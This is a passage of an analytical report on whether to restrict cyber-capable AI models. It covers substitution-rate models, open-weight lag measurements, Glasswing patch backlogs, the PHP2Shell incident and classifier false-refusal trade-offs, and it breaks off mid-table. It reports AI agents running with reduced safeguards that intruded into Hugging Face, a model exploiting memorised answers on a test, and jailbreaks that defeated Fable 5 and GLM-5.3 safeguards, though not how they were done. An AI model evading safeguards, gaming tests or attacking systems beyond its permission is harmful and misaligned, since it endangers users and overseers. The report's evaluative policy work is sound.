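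Release can also add more to attackers' abilities than to defenders' at a given date, even if attackers find substitutes faster. The chance that attackers still have no substitute after t years is e^(−st), so release adds qe^(−st) to their expected ability, where q is how useful the AI model is to them. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of s = 2 per year and defenders at d = 0.5, but the model's usefulness is 5 to attackers and 1 to defenders. After a year, release adds 0.68 to attackers' expected ability and 0.61 to defenders'.

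Faster substitution still weakens the case for a restriction. In a simpler version, where harm rises in proportion to ability, publishing the weights becomes better than controlled access once s passes a threshold:

s* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

θ is the net loss from release if skilled attackers would never find a substitute, as a share of the harm they would do with the published AI model. If they would do $100 million of harm and the other effects of release are worth $25 million, the net loss is $75 million and θ is 0.75. The threshold is then 1.05, which means an average wait of about 11 months for a substitute. At that rate, attackers would do $75 million of harm even under a restriction. Release would add another $25 million of harm, which its benefits would just offset.

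If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits of release, θ is above 1 and no rate of substitution makes release better. This holds even if a state already has an equally capable AI model. A restriction then doesn't reduce what that state can do, but it may still be worth having for its effect on everyone else.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at a rate of m per year and the window lasts T years, the chance of this is:

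m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders take two years on average (m = 0.5), attackers take three months (s = 4) and the window lasts a year. The chance that defenders finish before attackers and before the window closes is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.110. An endless window would raise it only to 0.111. If defenders take about five months (m = 2.5) and attackers about a year (s = 0.95), a three-month window gives 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−0.86)), or about 0.42. A one-year window raises the chance to 0.70.

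A longer window is therefore useful when defenders are faster than attackers but need more time to finish. When attackers are much faster, speeding up deployment is better. Doubling m to 1 in the first case raises the chance from 11% to about 20%.

The formula describes one typical defender and ignores leaks from the selected group. It also counts protection as a failure if it arrives a day after the attackers' substitute, although it would still stop later attacks. The value m = 2.5 is an assumption, so the result depends heavily on how quickly defenders really patched.

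### Which policy came out best

With the baseline numbers, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scores −1.067 on the welfare scale, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the analysis's two-year maximum.

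Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy was best, first with the main input ranges and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
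| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey picked to illustrate the arguments. Nobody has estimated how likely each combination is, so the 43.6% is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the right choice for a real AI model. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations. With the main ranges, the window is best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of these it is almost tied with the next policy.

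The results are more useful for showing which facts matter. This table shows how often controlled access is best when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its main range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible losses from controlled access itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

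The possible losses from controlled access include a break-in at the provider and political misuse of the provider's power over users. Within these ranges, the amount of opportunistic misuse makes about three times as much difference as the speed of substitution. A developer that studies only how soon rivals will catch up could therefore miss the more important number, how many unskilled people would misuse the AI model if they had it.

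### How far open-weight models trail

Commey's substitution rates are assumptions, but testers have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In April, the safety research firm Lyptus Research had estimated the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

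AISI tested AI models on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, and in simulated networks where a model must carry out a long chain of attack steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models four months older. In the simulated networks, it only matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks.

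Claims made soon after a release can be too strong. In July, *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), by Georgetown University researchers Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, cited early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 might equal the latest US models at hacking. Fuller tests by AISI and by CAISI, the US testing centre, did not support this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a closed model released four months earlier, in February.

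Mythos Preview was a harder test of whether open-weight models could keep up, because it was such a large jump in ability, and at first they did not. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

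Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos Preview on complete exploits. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

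Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So the public got an open-weight substitute for Mythos Preview's exploit writing less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's tests as evidence that defenders' head start over attackers with similar models has ended. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. They put it about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI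 models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a somewhat longer lag for the same model.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Open-weight models seem to come closest to closed models on short, separate tasks and to fall behind on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The testing firm Vals compared an unspecified DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. DeepSeek reached 73% of the objectives overall and OpenAI's model about 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach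 another, DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model reached 27.

Some tests also overstate the ability of AI models that have seen the answers. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But memory can't explain every good result. The firm A Security planted flaws in new web applications that no AI model could have seen. GLM-5.3 found 86% of the flaws per run, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93%. Both matched or beat five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not the strongest available by then.

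Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match this result in the first half of 2027. Past lags are a weak guide, though, because one unusually good release can change the gap.

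### What a six-month lag means for a restriction

Suppose skilled attackers wait six months on average for a substitute, so s = 2 per year, about twice Commey's baseline rate. If defenders take about five months to deploy protection, a one-year window would succeed 55% of the time instead of 70%. In the duration formula for balancing costs and benefits, cutting the average wait from eight months to six would shorten the best restriction from 11 months to about eight.

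Both results assume that substitutes arrive at random. If a substitute always arrived after exactly six months, the defenders' chance would be about 71%, because attackers would never get one early. A predictable lag is better for defenders than an unpredictable one with the same average. Repeated measurements like AISI's therefore have some value for planning.

Attackers may also wait less than the lag between release dates if they steal access or use a rival's closed model. In June, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that some sceptics already considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But GPT-5.5 is hosted, so it is a full substitute only for attackers who can get past its safeguards and monitoring.

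Attackers may also need more time because people who can download an AI model can't always run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to Commey, and Tom's Hardware says that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. This is an obstacle for a lone amateur, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

The running costs are already low. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. Kumari reports that Anthropic used a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to combine two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40. This took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention. Both cases started from known flaws, so they are stronger evidence of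 a danger to people who are slow to update than of a supply of secret new attacks.

### Distillation, theft and resale

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading US models within months, partly through distillation, according to Just Security. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation extremely hard to stop.

Still, a company can only distil answers that it can get. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit results. This would make sense if safeguards and restricted access had kept the US models' best exploit work out of the copied answers. In that case, a restriction would delay substitutes as well as withhold the original model, and estimating s from widely available models would overestimate how fast attackers catch up with a restricted one. The effect has limits, since Z.ai nearly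 matched the exploit results of Mythos Preview, which the public never had access to. Other strong US models were public by then and may have helped.

Attackers can also try to gain access to the restricted model itself. Just Security reports that by mid-May at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. This may be the contractors' case described earlier. Commey also counts access bought through intermediaries as a substitute. An attacker can use a hosted model through a reseller without opening an account, which weakens both identity checks and bans.

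Stolen or resold access does less damage than published weights because the developer can revoke it and because it helps only the group that has it and that group's buyers. If someone stole and published the weights, however, the restriction would lose nearly all its effect on attackers.

### Which models attackers have used

Test results show what attackers could use, which may differ from what they choose. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, a hosted product, even though its developer could watch them. They may have cared more about convenience or better results than about secrecy. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

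The July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face is poor evidence about attackers' choices. According to Commey, an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. No outside attacker had that model.

By autumn 2026, attackers who wanted a strong AI model without monitoring could use GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. This casts doubt on Commey's baseline assumption that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, though some casual users will give up after one refusal.

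Published cases probably exaggerate how often attackers use hosted models, because nobody can monitor downloaded open-weight models. A count of known cases therefore can't show that attackers avoid open-weight models, or that they have abandoned hosted ones, as Saxe expects them to.

### Defenders can use the same substitutes

An open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's mathematical model leaves this out because it treats the two groups' waits as independent. When GLM-5.3 came out, any difference in delay between the two groups depended on how soon each could put it to use.

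Some defenders are quick to use the models available to them. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, commercial AI models refused to analyse the company's attack records because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, Commey recounts.

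Both companies have expert staff, which small hospitals often lack. A hospital's managers may also refuse to use a Chinese AI model. Criminals need hardware and skill too, but they don't need a manager's approval.

If defenders could use a six-month-old substitute as readily as attackers, s and d would both be 2 and a restriction would give neither side more access time. If the defenders' rate stayed at 0.70, attackers would find substitutes almost three times as fast as defenders. The measured lag is consistent with both cases, so we also need to know how long excluded defenders take to get a substitute working. A developer can shorten that wait by admitting more of those defenders to trusted access, without publishing any weights.

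## Whether defenders use the time a restriction buys

Repairing a software flaw takes four steps: someone finds it, a maintainer writes a fix, distributors package the fix and send it out, and the people who run the software install it. A machine stays exposed until the fix is installed. In 2026 AI sped up the first step far more than the others.

### Project Glasswing's first weeks

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the programme's results up to 22 May, about six weeks after launch. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Aspen Digital's count of 1,587 serious flaws is therefore about 45% too high.

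Maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 high-severity or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report. It had reported some of the 530 without an outside check, relying on Claude's own rating of them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded, which is why some had asked for slower reporting. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this probably leaves out the slowest repairs, because 455 flaws were still unpatched in May. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the lack of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

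Companies often fixed their own code faster than open-source projects did. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The roughly 50 partners together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Customers of another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Controlling the code may therefore have mattered more for fixing flaws than having access to the strongest model.

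### From May to November

The table compares the open-source results in May, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* (2026), with those in November, from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). It covers flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
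| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The confirmed flaws include duplicates of known flaws and some that maintainers will probably never fix. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, Anthropic sent 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

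Patching was the slowest of these stages. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 23 patches a week, clearing them would take nearly four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch. The 90-day window no longer explains much of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports more than five months after that date.

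The pace of repair also hardly changed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quotes a dashboard total of 421 patches in early September, which works out at 20 to 27 a week both before and after that date. Several industry projects to help maintainers began during these months, so either the projects had not yet taken effect or new work used up the extra help.

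VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its dashboard (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That count is probably too low, since VulnCheck had itself linked 442 published flaw records to Anthropic's work.

Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. This is better evidence of harmful delay than the jump in duplicates from two in September to about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck thinks the jump came from other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic held them back, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings.

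Claude's severity ratings were often too high. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while maintainers put only 51.3% there, according to Garrity. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings could easily spend scarce time on the wrong flaws.

### Who checks the reports

Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports, without a human check, to maintainers who ask for them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were duplicates and one was wrong.

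Maintainers had mixed results with the scanner. The encryption project wolfSSL found only two false reports among 74, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Daniel Stenberg of curl credited the scanner with helping to find one of the project's most serious flaws in years. But by November he had assessed 25 of 34 reports and rejected 19 as not security flaws. He confirmed the other six as low in severity, according to VulnCheck.

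Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a different approach, in which security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and then help write the patches. This costs more per flaw, but it adds capacity at the slowest stage.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of the websites whose programming language outsiders can identify use PHP, according to the Center for AI Safety. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

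AI made the flaws in PHP easy to find. The security company Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. In October the security company Chainguard found the problem in one night by giving a leading AI model the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", according to a statement by its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Chainguard already knew that something was wrong with PHP, which was a useful hint.

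Writing the fix took 71 days from Calif's report. A PHP developer had noticed signs of one flaw as early as 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026). Some possible fixes could have broken existing programs, and the security team could not agree on which to use. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work, later called this a structural failure and began changing its rules so that a majority vote can settle such disputes.

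The Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). From July, the security team also had to handle more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports. Researchers used Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red in the investigation, @IT reports, but people still had to judge the reports and choose the fix.

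### The broken embargo

PHP's developers gave the patches to Linux distributors and other suppliers under an embargo so that all users could update at the same time. They planned to publish on 22 October. Two days earlier, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online, and the developers moved the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of the attack by mistake. On the morning of the release, Chainguard shipped patched software more than six hours early, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Attackers could study the patched software while most users still had no fix.

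One of the first people to post the reference numbers was a consultant with no connection to the project, whose contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP* (2026). Secrets become harder to keep as more people share them. If 30 organisations each have a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. A defender-first window for an AI model has the same weakness, since each added partner could leak.

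Some attackers may have known about the flaws before any of these mistakes. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the release, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

### Installing the PHP fix

How quickly a website got the fix depended mostly on who had to install it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed about 88,000 live websites running supported but unpatched versions of PHP.

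| Websites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies that update PHP for customers | 96% | 96% |
| Cloud servers that owners update themselves | 13% | 23% |

These shares are minimums, because some servers install a fix without changing the version number they report. But the gap is far too wide for that to be a likely explanation. Most of the cloud sites that did not change were already out of date before anyone announced the flaws.

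Updating slowed quickly. Owners updated about 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the rate had fallen to about 346,000 a day by the following Monday. At the end of October, 29.6 million services still appeared vulnerable, and roughly 24 million ran unsupported versions, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Owners running unsupported versions usually had to move to a newer version of PHP, which can mean rewriting parts of a website.

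For websites with managed hosting, writing the fix was the slowest step. It took 71 days, while installation took two. Installation may well take longer on servers that owners update themselves, and some of those servers will never get the fix.

The damage was much smaller than one might expect from these numbers. About three weeks after the release, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). In one case, hackers linked to China took control of 25 servers, Entrevue reports. Attackers have to adapt the method to each server's exact configuration, which makes mass attacks difficult. Many organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police, had also taken websites offline until they could install the fix. The next flaw might be easier to exploit. In November,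 less than a month after the emergency, PHP's developers released another update listing 18 flaws, several of them critical, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws across all* (2026).

### Overload in October

In October, Microsoft also issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude's help, according to the Center for AI Safety. Large vendors can evidently fix many flaws, but each fix creates work for their customers. The US government's flaw database added more than 17,000 entries in each of October and November, about four times the monthly average for 2025, IPinfo reports. Patching in a hurry also has risks. In November, the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's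 internal network.

Incident responders were busy at the same time. Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported sharp rises in October, though they measured different things, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

| Firm | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for response teams from regular customers up fivefold |
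| Sygnia | Attacks up threefold on a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41% on a year earlier, with no rise in severe ones |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents flat on a year earlier, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat on a year earlier |

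Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that on 29 October alone the firm turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Some other companies had also publicly discussed refusing new customers. A capacity target is meant to prevent this kind of overload.

Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at Rapid7, doubted that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders, because the firm's extra cases were mostly minor. If the same was true elsewhere, the October surge was more in the number of attacks than in the harm each one did. The flat case counts at Sophos and Huntress are harder to interpret. Their customers may have been safer, or the firms may have been too full to take on more cases. At Sophos, the average incident also took about 23% more paid time, so a limit based on the number of cases would have missed the extra work.

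These firms sell help with cyberattacks, so they have some commercial interest in publishing alarming figures. But turning away customers is costly, so Sygnia's account is fairly convincing evidence of a shortage at that firm. The survey can't show how widespread the shortage was in the industry.

### What the restrictions may have achieved

The effect of the restrictions has to be inferred, because nobody observed the same months without them. Defenders' head start had ended by the end of August, when attackers could download an open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. By then, maintainers had patched roughly 420 of about 26,000 possible open-source flaws, or less than 2%. At 23 patches a week, another month of delay would have added about 100. The partners' repairs to their own software could have been worth much more, but there is no complete count of them.

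The value of each patch depends on whether attackers would otherwise have used the flaw. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it linked to Anthropic, and considers this a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the flaws were patched before attackers could use them.

PHP is a clearer example of a useful head start. Defenders had a working attack 67 days before the first known attempt to exploit the flaws, and they released the fix four days after that attempt. If they had started on 17 October and worked at the same pace, the fix would have arrived in late December. They would surely have worked faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to finish in four days. The restrictions account for only part of the head start, because researchers also found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ordinary users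 could access with safeguards.

The October surge may be an overload that would have come in the spring without the restrictions, or the restrictions may have made it worse by keeping most defenders from preparing. It came soon after a strong open-weight model became available, which slightly favours the first explanation. But freely available tools for running AI agents were also spreading, and experts blame them for much of the rise, according to The Business Times.

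Anthropic could test the second account by comparing break-ins at the organisations that joined Glasswing in June with those at similar organisations that did not. The members were mostly large and important, so comparing them with the average company would be misleading. If the similar organisations suffered many more break-ins, that would be evidence that early access protected members and that excluding others left them more exposed.

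Extra time alone would probably do little for servers whose owners rarely install updates. IPinfo found that owners acted quickly when missing a deadline would break something or after an attack. When Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting a certificate used by many US universities, the share of university addresses still relying on it fell from 88% to 9% in a week. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, the number of control panels reachable from the internet fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month, mostly because owners disconnected them. A restriction would protect more of these servers if hosting companies and governments used the time to turn on automatic updates.

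## How well safeguards stop misuse, and what they cost legitimate users

Defenders without early access to a restricted model have to use publicly available ones, whose safeguards sometimes block security work. Safeguards can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a legitimate one, which is called a false refusal.

A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. No threshold separates the two perfectly, because a maintainer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

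### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The table uses invented numbers to compare three thresholds for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 91.7% |
| Middle | 99 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 99.0% |
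| Strict | 99.9 of 100 | 49,995 (5%) | 99.8% |

At the middle threshold, the classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. Yet 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common. If one request in 100 were harmful, half of the blocked requests would be harmful.

Catching the last few harmful requests also causes far more false refusals per request caught. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one causes about 1,000 extra false refusals for each extra harmful request caught, while moving from the middle one to the strict one causes about 44,000. If a false refusal wastes a dollar of somebody's time, the second move is worthwhile only if an average harmful request would do more than $44,000 of damage. That is easy to believe for help with a pandemic pathogen but doubtful for most fraud.

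The same arithmetic supports a looser threshold for vetted users. If vetting removes 90% of harmful requests, the middle threshold blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, up from about 100.

A developer can make almost any safeguard look good by reporting only how often it lets misuse through, or only how often it blocks legitimate requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* measures both by pairing each of its roughly 1,000 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts and the worst possible score on the harmless ones. Anthropic's launch results for Fable 5 show why the second measure matters. Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test involving flaws in Firefox and 83.8% on CyberGym, another security test, according to Box's *What security leaders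 should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Fable 5 scored zero on both. This is a good result against attackers, but it also means that defenders could not use Fable 5 for work requiring the same skills.

### The classifier added to Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon still got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the model's suspension.

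Before restoring the model on 1 July, Anthropic added a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often. If programmers sent ten million harmless coding requests a day, wrongly refusing even an extra 0.5% of them would mean 50,000 more interruptions.

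The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how much misuse the safeguards stop overall. Anthropic says the technique did little for attackers. Every other model the company tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier probably prevented very little misuse while wrongly refusing legitimate requests from programmers. The best argument for adding it is that a technique that works on easy tasks might later be extended to dangerous ones.

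Researchers at CAISI, the US testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they found both versions "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, though the report comes from the company being tested. Since the researchers also praised the old safeguards, their finding isn't evidence that the new classifier made much difference.

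### Safeguards can be strong without being perfect

Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests from examples, and no set of examples teaches it that boundary exactly. According to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, US officials wanted Fable 5 to have safeguards that nobody could bypass before it returned. Security experts told WIRED that this was impossible. When the model returned, Anthropic said it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

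Developers can still make jailbreaks much harder to find. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results of 1,500 attacks that the research nonprofit FAR.AI made on each of four leading models in July 2026, looking for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI defines these as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

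| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI used publicly documented methods, so its zero results don't rule out success by a skilled team with new methods. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. The security startup Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This weakening is a more serious problem for a near-zero target than for the other two, since a patient attacker may need to succeed only once.

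Because safeguards differ so much between companies, one company also achieves less by being strict. A criminal whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, while honest users of Fable 5 still face false refusals. Strict safeguards remain useful if the model with weaker safeguards is much less capable.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A near-zero target can't require that no jailbreaks exist, so whoever sets it must decide which ones count. Without an agreed severity scale, a government can treat a trivial jailbreak as an emergency, or a developer can dismiss a dangerous one. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes FAR.AI's experience of reporting jailbreaks to companies, which listen but dispute how severe the problem is and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

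In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with levels from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a similar scale. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

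| Criterion | A score of zero | A score of three |
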